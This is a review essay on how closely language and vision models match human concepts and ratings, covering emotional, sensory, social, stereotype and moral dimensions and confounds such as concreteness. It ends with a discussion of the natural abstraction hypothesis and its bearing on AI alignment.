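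Professions are probably among the easier social concepts for a model to learn. They appear constantly in newspapers and encyclopaedias, and most have a characteristic workplace, training or set of tools, while citizenship and fairness have no such concrete details. None of these results cover personality traits, ethnic or religious groups, moral terms or values. GloVe's score for professions is therefore weak evidence about the concepts on which models and people should agree least, according to the folk-biology prediction.

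Evaluative words also pose a problem that professions don't, because opposites such as "kind" and "cruel" appear in many of the same contexts. Both describe how one person treats another, yet people would hardly call them similar. A model that learns only which words appear in similar contexts may put them close together. Xu and colleagues found signs that newer models are better at separating similarity from association. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity, Llama's correlation with the ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText. A test of moral terms or personality traits could therefore give very different results for an older model like GloVe and a newer one like Llama.

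## Do language models match people on the social and emotional content of words?

Similarity judgments show which concepts a model groups together, but not what it associates with each one. Two people might agree that a funeral is more like a wedding than a bus, but disagree about how sad or sociable a funeral is. To study these associations, researchers ask people and models to rate words on named dimensions, such as pleasantness or smell, or to list whatever comes to mind for each word. Language models match people well on many social and emotional ratings, contrary to what the folk-biology prediction would suggest, but poorly on the lists.

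### Ratings of feelings, senses and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025; not the team that used Llama as a reverse dictionary), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four language models with two collections of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on non-sensory dimensions, including valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting or calming it is) and dominance (how much control the word makes someone feel). In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses and through actions of five body parts. The two collections share 4,442 words. When the models replied that they had no body, the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

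The table gives correlations with people's average ratings for two of the models. Some of the figures come from an earlier version of the study by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Dominance | 0.62 | 0.63 |
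| Touch | – | 0.76 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Hand and arm actions | – | 0.66 |
| Foot and leg actions | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 for the non-sensory dimensions and 0.57 for the sensory and motor ones. GPT-3.5's medians were 0.64 and 0.35.

People may agree less about some dimensions than others, so Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people. On all seven non-sensory dimensions, they found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other. GPT-4 also met this standard on four of the six sensory dimensions and two of the five motor dimensions. The other three models met it in 9 of 21 non-sensory comparisons and in no sensory or motor comparisons.

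Valence has the highest correlation, which suggests that evaluative meaning is not the hardest kind for models to share with people. But the study compares different properties of the same words, not different kinds of concept. People can rate "heron" for valence and "judge" for sight, and both words count towards every dimension. The result shows that text contains a lot of information about what people consider good or bad, but not that models match people better on evaluative concepts than on living kinds.

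The advantage also doesn't extend to every emotional dimension. GPT-4's correlations for arousal and dominance were lower than those for touch and sight. This is partly because people's own ratings of arousal are less consistent. The Glasgow ratings correlated with those in another collection at only 0.62 for arousal, compared with 0.93 for valence. When the researchers used other collections of human ratings, GPT-4's correlation for arousal fell to 0.43, while its correlation for grasping, their nearest substitute for hand and arm actions, was 0.88.

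The models' weakness on movement is more consistent than their weakness on the senses. Using representational similarity analysis, Xu and colleagues compared how people and models relate words to one another across all the dimensions in a domain. For the two GPT models, the match was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory dimensions, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower for movement. For Google's two models, PaLM and Gemini, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

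### Do models need pictures to learn about the senses?

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether the newer models improved most on dimensions related to vision. For each of the 18 dimensions, they calculated how strongly people's ratings on that dimension correlate with their ratings for sight. These correlations explained 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

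Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome this kind of comparison as a way to distinguish what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses. But the models should then differ only in whether they learned from pictures, and GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. GPT-3.5's score of 0.26 for ease of imagining is also suspiciously low given its 0.71 on concreteness, a closely related dimension. The wording of the question may be the cause. The researchers' checks against other ratings don't rule this out, because they covered only dimensions where the models had done well.

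Newer models give reason to doubt that pictures are necessary. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 dimensions. The table shows how closely some of these models' ratings correlate with people's. The sensory column averages five dimensions, such as colour and taste, and the column for feelings and thoughts includes emotion and morality. Social content and movement are single dimensions.

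| Model | Sensory | Social | Feelings and thoughts | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

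Qwen3 8B, which learned only from text, did far better on sensory ratings than Qwen3-VL 8B, which also processes pictures. The small version of Llama scored below zero on sensory ratings and the large version scored 0.73, although both learned only from text. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes work by Wu and colleagues in which fine-tuning models on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved their sensory and motor ratings.

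Smaller models usually match people's ratings much better on social content than on sensory content. The leading models of early 2026 do about equally well on both, or slightly better on sensory content. The advantage that Xu and colleagues found for non-sensory meaning may therefore have been partly a weakness of 2023 models. Most of the models still score poorly on movement, but that score depends on a single question about "self-motion", so the question's wording could have a large effect.

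### Two ceilings for the same ratings

*The Grounding Gap* gives two human ceilings for these ratings, and they lead to different conclusions. The main text puts the ceiling at about 0.89. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averages 0.76, which is about 0.1 lower. An appendix puts the ceiling at 0.78 and describes the best models as essentially reaching it.

The paper shows how it derived only the lower figure. Chlapanis and colleagues estimated a ceiling for each of the 14 dimensions, ranging from 0.62 for polarity (good or bad) to 0.91 for visual form, and averaged them. The same method could produce 0.89 only if every dimension except polarity were almost exactly at the maximum:

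(0.62 + 13 × 0.91) / 14 = 0.889

The two figures may measure different things. The lower one, 0.78, estimates how well the average ratings of two separate panels, each of about 24 people, would correlate. A perfect model should correlate with one panel's average at the square root of that, or about 0.88. The higher figure is close to this, though the paper doesn't say it was calculated this way. If this interpretation is right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matches a panel about as well as a second panel would, but a better model is still possible.

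Valence ratings from two separate collections correlated at 0.93 in Xu and colleagues' study, so the ceiling for polarity may be low because the question about it was less clear, rather than because people disagree about what is good.

### Listing what comes to mind

In property generation, people or models receive a word and list whatever comes to mind. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated two earlier human studies of this kind with the same 21 models. In the first, the task was to list four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". These words illustrate the coding categories. A hug is something people can sense, friends are social, joy is an internal state, and the sun is a verbal association.

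For each word, the researchers calculated the share of properties in each category. They then correlated the model's shares with people's shares across all the words, and averaged the results for the four categories:

mean r = (r_sensory + r_internal + r_social + r_verbal) / 4

A model can therefore produce the right amount of social content overall and still score badly by attaching it to the wrong words. The other study asked for five clues for each word and used different categories. The table compares the results with those for ratings.

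| Task | Lowest and highest model scores | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing: 293 abstract nouns | 0.20 to 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing: 236 abstract words | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Listing: 119 concrete words | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.92 or 0.97 |
| Rating: 751 nouns | 0.30 to 0.76 | 0.78 |

The paper gives both ceilings for concrete words, but every model is far below even the lower one. For the abstract nouns, the models listed more verbal associations than people did, and fewer feelings and other internal states. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, even though they came from different companies.

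Larger models didn't do better. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest score on the abstract nouns, but Qwen3 8B scored almost as high and Gemma 3 27B scored lowest. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. More runs would hardly have changed the scores, since running one model 100 times instead of 10 raised its score by only about 0.01.

The models matched people somewhat better on which words received social properties than on which received sensory ones. Averaged over the 21 models, the correlation with people was 0.35 for social properties, 0.28 for sensory ones, 0.27 for internal states and 0.22 for verbal associations. All of these correlations are low, however, and neither people nor models listed many social properties.

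In the second study, every model matched people better on concrete words than on abstract ones, with averages of 0.43 and 0.24. This would support the folk-biology prediction if the concrete words were mainly plants and animals and the abstract ones were mainly social and evaluative. But the paper doesn't separate living kinds from artefacts, or emotion words from other abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap between models and people is specific to abstract concepts, which goes too far because the best score for concrete words is only a little over half the ceiling.

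### Is the gap in the lists as large as it looks?

The comparison with the ceiling probably exaggerates the gap, because people's answers and models' answers had different coders. In the study of abstract nouns, the original German researchers had coded people's answers, while Chlapanis and colleagues used a language model to code the models' answers. That coding model agreed with a human annotator on 67 per cent of properties, whereas two of the original coders had agreed with each other on 77 per cent.

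The ceiling comes entirely from answers that the original team coded, so disagreement between the two teams over coding lowers the models' scores without lowering the ceiling. The human participants also answered in German, while the models received English translations. Chlapanis and colleagues coded some of the models' answers by hand and found that the average score changed by only about 0.01. Using a model as the coder therefore made little difference, but the original team might still have coded the same answers differently.

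Researchers could set a fairer ceiling by recoding half of the human participants' answers with the new coder and comparing the new codes with the original codes for the other half. This is possible for the second study, whose researchers published nearly 50,000 coded answers. Two human coders in that study agreed on only 64 per cent of properties, so the correction could matter.

In the second study, participants give clues so that another person can guess the word, and the instructions tell them not to list whatever comes to mind. The study therefore doesn't test spontaneous thought either. A low score means that models choose different clues from people, which could be because they use a different strategy rather than because they have a different concept.

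### Why can a model rate a dimension but leave it out of a list?

A model and a person could agree completely about how emotional a word is and still list different properties for it. A rating question specifies the dimension, so the model has to estimate only one quantity. To make a list, it has to select a few properties from hundreds of possible ones, without being told which kind matters. For example, a model might rate "justice" as highly emotional but list "law", "court", "fairness" and "equality", because those words often appear near "justice" in text. A person who has been cheated might give the same rating but list "anger".

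In vision models, linear probes showed a similar difference between having information and giving it weight. Chlapanis and colleagues tested whether language models hold the information that their lists leave out. They examined two small Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that are easier to interpret. They collected features that responded to at least five nouns of the same kind, then measured how active each feature was when the model was about to list a word's properties. For most dimensions, the activity of the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did.

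Those correlations are probably too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the best features and to measure how well they matched. Some features were also much narrower than the dimensions they matched. For example, one feature that had a correlation of 0.38 with the social ratings seemed to respond to family and kinship.

When the researchers increased the activity of a social feature in the model, the share of social properties it listed rose by 14.7 percentage points. Doing the same with a feature for internal states raised the share of those properties by 9.4 points. But making a model mention feelings more often doesn't make it mention them for the same words as people do, and the researchers say that this intervention doesn't close the gap.

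The researchers attribute the excess of verbal associations to training on predicting the next word. That is plausible, but developers also train models to give informative answers, which may favour definitions over personal reactions. Comparing models before and after this second kind of training would help separate the two causes. The researchers also doubt that larger models or better text training will close the gap. Size alone didn't help in their results, but they used only one prompt for each study. A prompt that asked for memories or feelings might produce much more human-like lists.

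### Ten dimensions of meaning in Mandarin

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared how 20 people and five models rated 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, including perception, movement, socialness, emotion and animacy. They defined animacy as how far a word relates to humans, other living beings, agency or biological activity. "Father" scored 7 out of 7 for animacy, and "soap" scored 1.

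From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, the models' ratings became more like people's on every dimension except emotion and animacy. The match on those two wasn't necessarily poor. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 already had a correlation of 0.90 for valence, which left little room for improvement. Most of the Mandarin words were also close to neutral, with an average of 0.3 on a scale from −6 to 6, so there was little variation to predict.

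The result for animacy is more surprising given folk biology, because whether something is alive should be among the easiest things for people and models to agree on. But the definition of animacy also covers agency, and the words came from stories about people, so the ratings depend on more than telling animals and plants from objects.

Hong and colleagues report that language models and people differ most on animacy, emotion and socialness. They base this mainly on brain recordings rather than on the ratings. One person told eight stories in a scanner, and 22 others later listened to the stories in the same kind of scanner. The researchers used the word ratings to predict the listeners' brain activity from the speaker's. Overall, the models' ratings predicted the listeners' activity about as well as people's did, but the pattern across brain regions differed most for animacy.

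Every model's emotion ratings improved the predictions even after the researchers accounted for all the human ratings. This could mean that models represent emotion differently from people, or that their ratings captured something real that 20 human raters missed. The evidence of a difference is weaker for socialness, because only GPT-3.5's and GPT-4o's socialness ratings improved the predictions in this way, and GPT-3.5's ratings did so on almost every dimension.

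### What models expect of social groups

A model may match the average rating of a social word but represent the people it refers to as too alike. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied this using four inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art. They asked 300 people to name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that an image brought to mind. For each of five pairs of contrasting groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or introverts and extroverts, 300 other participants predicted what members of the two groups would answer. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks, taking on the identity of a group member in the first.

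The researchers measured the variety of the answers by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers that are a particular word, and the sum covers all the words. H is zero if everyone gives the same word and rises as answers spread over more words. H was lower for both models than for people, for every pair of groups and in both tasks.

To measure how much the groups' answers differed, the researchers had a language model guess which group each set of answers came from. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 46 to 60 per cent for people's own reactions to the images, so real group differences were small. It was 57 to 79 per cent for people's predictions about the groups, and 71 to nearly 100 per cent for the models' predictions.

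Even when the other model did the sorting, accuracy was 7 to 27 percentage points higher for the models' predictions than for people's, so the gap was not just due to a model finding its own answers easier to sort. The models therefore produced sharp differences, while people exaggerated small ones. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination", because the models' predictions also had little connection with the answers that either people or the models gave in the first task.

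The researchers showed GPT-4o mini a participant's answers for three images and asked it to predict the answers for a fourth. Its predictions varied more than when it had only a group label, but still less than people's answers did. The paper's abstract calls this fine-tuning, but the method it describes only adds the answers to the prompt. Training the model on many people's answers could have a different effect.

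The size of the difference also may not generalise. Both models are small and were already dated by 2026. The participants who made predictions had first been told, falsely, that research had found significant differences between the groups, which probably encouraged them to exaggerate. The task also measures beliefs about how groups react to strange pictures, which are only loosely related to the meaning of "Republican" or "introvert". Still, a concept of a social group includes some idea of how much its members vary, and these models underestimated that variation, a problem that average ratings would miss.

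### Whose moral judgments do models match?

Rating how strongly a word relates to morality is different from judging what is right. A model and a person could agree that "abortion" is a moral matter but disagree about whether abortion is acceptable. Societies also disagree about what is acceptable, so researchers compare models' judgments with international surveys, such as the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys.

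*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to contrasting moral statements about a behaviour, such as drinking alcohol, to score how justifiable the behaviour is. Researchers then correlate these scores with survey answers from different countries.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models generally matched the surveys poorly. They rated most topics as more acceptable, and as more widely agreed on, than the survey answers showed. Their outputs were closest to the rather liberal views common in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Larger models and multilingual models did not reflect cultural differences noticeably better.

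The scoring method may affect such results, because the probabilities a model assigns to statements can differ from the judgment it gives when asked. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) therefore scores every model both ways. For the explicit judgment, the model reasons briefly and then gives a number, five times for each question.

Asking a language model a question in another language doesn't reliably produce the judgments of people who speak that language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used moral dilemmas that speakers of several languages had judged, along with information about those speakers' values. The models' judgments changed with the language, but the changes only partly matched its speakers' values. A model that answers differently in Arabic and English may therefore match neither group of speakers well.

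These results also limit what we can conclude from the high correlations for valence. The Glasgow ratings came from people connected with one British university, and their average age was about 22. Most people would probably agree with them that "party" is pleasant and "disease" unpleasant. But on words such as "alcohol" or "divorce", a model that agrees with young people in Glasgow may disagree with most people in another country.

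## What other than the kind of concept could explain the differences?

Most social words are more abstract than a word like "heron", some are far more common in writing, and a vision model may have seen many more pictures of dogs than of weddings. Any of these differences could make networks match human concepts better for one kind than the other, even if the kind itself had no effect. The best evidence for separating these factors comes from studies that change one and keep the others the same.

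### Concreteness

If concreteness explains the differences, models should match people as well on "aunt" and "judge" as on equally concrete words for animals and furniture. They should match people less well on abstract words like "citizenship" and "fairness". If the kind of concept matters, models should match people less well on "aunt" than on "heron", even though people can see both aunts and herons.

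To test this, researchers need separate measures of concreteness and social content. *Machine individuality* (2026) describes human ratings of concreteness, on a scale from 1 to 5, for about 37,000 English words. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 4.89 for "bicycle" and 1.45 for "justice". *Quantifying social semantics* (Diveica, Pexman and Binney, 2022) analyses ratings of 8,388 English words by 539 people, who judged from 1 to 7 how far each word refers to something social, such as a role, an interaction, an institution or a value. "Friendship" scored 7.00 and "mother" 6.67, while "eucalyptus" scored 1.05, "crocodile" 1.09 and "sleeve" 1.17.

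The correlation between social content and concreteness was −0.32, so the two share only about 10 per cent of their variation. Words with a lot of social content range from the concrete "mother" to the abstract "political", while words with little social content are mostly concrete. Concrete social words to compare with animals are therefore easier to find than abstract words with no social content.

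These ratings can't replace the distinction between living kinds, artefacts and social concepts, because "crocodile" and "sleeve" both score near the bottom. They also combine agency, intentions, cooperation and roles into a single score, as *The Influence of Social Word Features on Early Word Learning* points out.

Diveica and colleagues also showed how to separate the effects of social content and concreteness. They predicted how quickly people recognise 6,926 words from both properties at once, along with others such as frequency. People recognised words with more social content slightly faster, and concreteness made no significant difference. The same analysis would work for agreement between models and people, but no published study appears to have used both ratings to predict it.

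There is evidence that concreteness alone affects agreement. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* compared five models with people's odd-one-out judgments of 40 German nouns. The researchers predicted each word's vector from its concreteness, subtracted the prediction and measured agreement again. Agreement fell by 20.6 per cent on average. The largest fall was for word2vec, where the correlation dropped from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, length or similarity of spelling in the same way never lowered agreement by as much as 7.6 per cent.

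This probably overstates the effect of concreteness for ordinary words, because the researchers chose a group of related nouns with widely varying concreteness and then took many of them from the two extremes. The estimate is also imprecise. Removing how easily people can picture a word didn't produce the same consistent drop, even though the two properties correlated at 0.93 for these nouns.

The result shows that models and people both separate concrete words from abstract ones, which raises the score for any set that contains both. It doesn't show that models match people better on concrete words. The effect could favour a set of social words that runs from "aunt" to "citizenship" over a set of bird names, which are all concrete.

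### What was in the training data?

About 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals, including 120 breeds of dog. The dataset has no comparable range of social roles or events. If this imbalance explains the high agreement on animals, the advantage for animals should be larger in models trained on ImageNet than in models trained on other pictures.

The evidence so far doesn't fit that prediction. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 tests, ImageNet models without a linear probe did worst on one of the animal dimensions. Learning to tell a beagle from a bloodhound may do little to teach a network to group both with other animals.

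The same study included networks trained on EcoSet, a collection whose labels are mostly everyday categories rather than breeds. Its creators hoped it would bring models closer to human perception, but the EcoSet networks matched people less well than the ImageNet ones. With a linear probe, AlexNet, an older network, matched 53.8 per cent of people's answers when trained on ImageNet and 51.3 per cent when trained on EcoSet. Replacing breeds with everyday categories was therefore not enough to raise agreement.

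Training on a broader set of labels can improve the match. One network matched 38.3 per cent of answers after training on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 44.6 per cent after training on a version with about 21,000. With a probe, the scores were 50.5 and 56.5 per cent. But a larger network of the same type gained nothing from the extra classes once it had a probe. The larger collection also contains many more pictures, so this comparison can't show whether the variety of labels or the number of pictures made the difference.

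None of these comparisons changed the balance between living things and artefacts in the training data. A direct test would train the same network twice on equal numbers of pictures, once with 400 animal classes and 100 artefact classes and once with those numbers reversed. If the network matched people better both times on the category with more classes, the make-up of the data would explain the gap.

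Such a test is harder to run on language models. Studdiford and colleagues found that agreement rose with the amount of text a model was trained on (r = 0.33), but they couldn't study what the text was about because developers document it poorly.

### Common words and words with several meanings

Word frequency could favour social concepts. The most social words in Diveica's ratings include "friend", "family" and "people", while the least social include "magnolia", "dragonfly" and "cellophane". The first group appears in far more of the sentences used to train a language model. This might partly explain why GloVe matched people better on professions than on birds, especially as many bird names have other meanings. If so, GloVe's advantage on professions should disappear when researchers compare common birds with rare professions.

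Studdiford and colleagues tested several such explanations together for their 128 objects. They measured how far apart each model and people placed each object, and fitted this equation:

d_ij = β₀ + β₁X₁ᵢ + … + β₉X₉ᵢ + u_j + e_ij

Here d_ij is the distance for object i and model j, the nine X values are properties of the object, u_j accounts for some models being worse than others overall, and e_ij is the residual. Each β measures how much one property matters when the other eight stay the same. Concreteness, typicality and having few meanings were associated with better agreement.

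This is the closest existing analysis to the one needed, but it has three gaps. All the items were objects, so concreteness varied little. Three of the nine properties were measures of frequency, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. Social content was not among the nine. Adding Diveica's ratings and a wider range of words would fill the main gap.

Even then, a word's frequency in ordinary text only approximates how often it appeared in a particular model's training data. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) had no access to the counts from their models' training, so they acknowledge in *Grounded Concreteness* that frequency may explain some of their results. They suggest using counts from large public collections of text, or choosing concrete and abstract words that are equally common.

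### Sets that fall into obvious groups

Neural networks and people tend to agree more on varied sets of concepts, and a set of animals may be more varied than a set of vegetables. If this explains the results, the advantage for animals should shrink when all the animals are monkeys. Professions should gain a similar advantage when the set consists of various kinds of soldiers, musicians and doctors.

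A model can get better at separating obvious groups without getting closer to people's judgments in general. Muttenthaler and colleagues made 50,000 triplets from labelled pictures, each with two pictures from one broad class and one from another. Models that were better at labelling ImageNet pictures were also better at finding the odd one out in these triplets (r = 0.70). But the correlation between labelling accuracy and agreement with people's judgments of THINGS objects was only 0.10. A test that uses a varied set of animals may therefore partly measure how well a model labels pictures.

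Researchers could control for clustering by choosing sets in which people's similarity judgments vary by the same amount, or by scoring only comparisons within a group. But this could remove the effect they are looking for. If they choose animals that don't form clusters, they are no longer testing Boster's explanation of why people agree about animals. Controlling for frequency doesn't carry this risk, because the folk-biology prediction doesn't depend on how often people write about an animal. A sensible approach is to report results for both a representative set of animals and a set matched for variety. If the advantage appears only in the representative set, clustering is probably the reason.

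### How a model learns, and from what

How a network is trained can affect how often it agrees with people, even when the training pictures stay the same. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared versions of the network ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. A version trained to reassemble scrambled pictures matched 39.6 per cent of people's answers, while one of the versions trained to label pictures matched 52.8 per cent. After a linear probe, the scores were 50.1 and 56.7 per cent, so about half the gap came from how the networks weighted information. Changing the type of network but not the training objective made little difference.

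In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) examined whether learning from captions helps models match people. In one task, 91 people learned which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each of 120 pictured gifts. The rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the picture was. The researchers trained a simple learning program on each of 86 models' representations of the same pictures, in the same order, and tested how well its estimates predicted people's choices. Versions of CLIP, which learned from captions, did best.

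CLIP had also learned from between 400 million and 2 billion pictures, many more than most of the other models. The researchers therefore compared models trained on the same collection of captioned pictures. Those that learned from the captions predicted people's choices better than those that learned only to recognise altered copies of the same picture, and models that did both were best. The number of pictures therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the extra information in the captions might still explain the difference, as Demircan and colleagues acknowledge. Their main comparison also combines the metal, food and animal rules, so it doesn't show whether captions help more with living things than with artefacts.

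For language models, the evidence on the effect of pictures conflicts. Roy and colleagues asked two large versions of Llama, one with vision and one without, to rate the concreteness of words. The ratings from the version with vision were closer to people's, and closest for the most concrete words. The version without vision showed a weaker trend that could have been due to chance. But Meta has said it left the language model's own weights unchanged when it added vision, so the two versions should give the same answers to questions without pictures. The cause of the difference is therefore unclear.

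Studdiford and colleagues found that learning from pictures did not help models match people's judgments of how similar objects are. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, models that had learned from pictures matched people slightly less well, but the study included few such models. Concreteness also does not fully explain why language models have trouble with sensory meaning. When Xu and colleagues split their words into a more concrete half and a more abstract half, GPT-4 showed broadly the same strengths and weaknesses in each.

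### An experiment that would isolate the kind of concept

The ideal experiment would cross living, artefact and social concepts with two levels each of concreteness, frequency and generality, giving 24 combinations. No living kind is as abstract as citizenship, so some combinations would be empty and the experiment needs two parts.

The main part would use only concrete words, which leaves 12 combinations. The table gives a possible example of each.

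| | Living | Artefact | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, common | bird | clothing | worker |
| General, rare | mollusc | crockery | clergy |
| Specific, common | dog | shirt | aunt |
| Specific, rare | heron | tureen | bailiff |

The smaller part would measure the effect of social content among abstract words. *The Flexible Role of Social Experience in the Processing of Abstract Concepts* shows this is possible. It used 120 abstract Chinese words, half with more social content, such as "honour", and half with less, such as "miracle". The researchers matched the groups for frequency, concreteness, familiarity and several other properties. Adding words such as "citizenship" would also show how much concreteness matters within the social domain.

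Every combination needs the same task because, as Chlapanis and colleagues note, ratings and lists of properties capture different things. If a study used ratings for animals and lists for virtues, we couldn't tell the effect of the task from the effect of the domain. An odd-one-out task with the same instructions throughout would avoid this. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) is a precedent for crossing properties in a similar task. People and language models judged which items were alike in size or in kind, and both categories had a similar spread of sizes.

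With 12 concepts, each combination would have 220 possible triplets, and the main part would have 2,640. If 25 people answered each triplet, that would make 66,000 answers, about a third more than Garcia and Isik collected for their social clips. To estimate a human ceiling for each combination, the researchers could use half of the answers to each triplet to identify the majority's choice and the other half to measure how often people make that choice. Using the same answers for both would make the ceiling too high, especially where people are evenly divided.

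Generality would be the hardest property to equate across domains. If Atran is right that artefacts have no ranks, there may be no level at which "shirt" corresponds to "dog". Testing concepts at two levels at least shows whether the order of the domains depends on the level chosen.

To include vision models, researchers would need pictures of the same concepts. They could start with *SocioLex-CZ*, which provides ratings of social meaning for 2,999 Czech words and 1,000 images. The pictures would need their own ceiling, since a photograph of a woman doesn't show whether she is an aunt. Researchers could then run the test on networks that differ only in their training to see whether the gap between domains depends on training.

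### How matching could change the result

Suppose a model matches 60 per cent of people's answers about living kinds and 50 per cent of those about social concepts. All the living kinds are concrete, but only a fifth of the social concepts are. These numbers and those in the table are invented. In both cases, the social average is 50 per cent.

| | Living, concrete | Social, concrete | Social, abstract |
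|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 60% | 58% | 48% |
| Case B | 60% | 52% | 49.5% |

In case A, comparing only concrete concepts reduces the gap from 10 points to 2. Now suppose the human ceiling is 68 per cent for the living kinds and 65 per cent for the concrete social concepts. The share of the distance from chance to the ceiling is then:

living: (60 − 33.3) / (68 − 33.3) = 0.77

social: (58 − 33.3) / (65 − 33.3) = 0.78

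In case A, the gap vanishes, so concreteness and disagreement between people explain all of it. In case B, the social figure is (52 − 33.3) / (65 − 33.3) = 0.59, still well below 0.77, so the kind of concept, or something else that the researchers haven't matched, would have to explain the remaining difference. Readers couldn't tell these cases apart if a study reported only the original scores of 60 and 50 per cent.

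Matching the words for frequency can also widen the gap between living and social kinds. If the social words were more common than the names of the living kinds, their frequency may have raised the model's social score. Replacing "aunt" with a rarer word like "bailiff" could then lower that score and reveal a difference that the original comparison partly hid.

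## Does agreement show that models and people found the same structure in the world?

A model and a person may both group robins with sparrows because each has learned a pattern that exists in nature, or because the model learned the grouping from what people have written and labelled. The difference matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that even a very different kind of mind would form most of the concepts people use.

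### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

1. **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
2. **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. **Convergence:** many different kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries.

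One of Wentworth's examples is a box of bouncing balls. Small uncertainties about their positions grow with every collision, so nobody can predict the positions for long. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Those three numbers are all that anyone outside the box can use, so any learner that needs to predict the box's effects has a reason to learn them.

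In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth extends the idea to living things. If only one tree were left in the universe, much of its genetic sequence would predict nothing far away. Because there are many genetically similar trees, a learner can find out about all of them from the sequence they share. Boster's explanation of why people agree about birds also relies on redundancy, but between the features of a bird.

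Wentworth claims that most human concepts are natural and planned to test this with simulations and trained models. Much of the later work listed in Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* is mathematical, so the most relevant evidence comes from researchers who compared models for other reasons.

### An argument from animals to values

If models match people well on animals and badly on values, that might seem to show which human concepts a machine would share. The argument has four premises:

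1. Models and people agree closely about living kinds and much less about values.
2. They agree about living kinds because they have found the same structure in the world.
3. They agree less about values because the world gives learners less reason to settle on one concept.
4. People need concepts such as welfare to say what they want from a powerful AI system.

A machine might therefore share our concept of a dog or a human body without sharing our concept of welfare. If it were asked to look after hospital patients, it might identify every patient and monitor their hearts perfectly, yet count someone under permanent sedation as doing well.

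The evidence for the first premise is mixed. GloVe matched people better on professions than on birds, and language models and people give similar ratings of how good or bad words are. Models matched international surveys of moral judgments poorly, but those surveys measure what people approve of rather than which concepts they have.

The third premise has a similar weakness, because low agreement can have other causes. A model may contain the relevant information but give it little weight, or people may disagree so much that no model could match them all. The fourth premise is plausible, though some instructions, such as "don't damage the patient's liver", rely mostly on concepts of physical things.

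### Did the models copy us?

One objection to the second premise is that models learn from people. If one witness has read another's statement, their agreement adds little evidence. Similarly, a language model trained on text that calls both lizards and dogs animals would group them together even if nothing in nature connected them.

How much a model can copy from people depends on its training. ImageNet labels identify which pictures show lizards, but not that lizards are more like dogs than like plants, and ViT-B failed to learn this. When a classifier agrees with people about something its labels leave out, copying is a less likely explanation.

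Copying is harder to separate from discovery when the concepts are social. Durstewitz and Buehler cite the philosopher John Searle's view that such concepts get much of their content from collective agreement. A banknote is money because people treat it as money, so how people talk about and use money is evidence of what money is. A model that learns about money from text is therefore learning from part of the phenomenon itself, whereas text about herons is only indirect evidence about herons.

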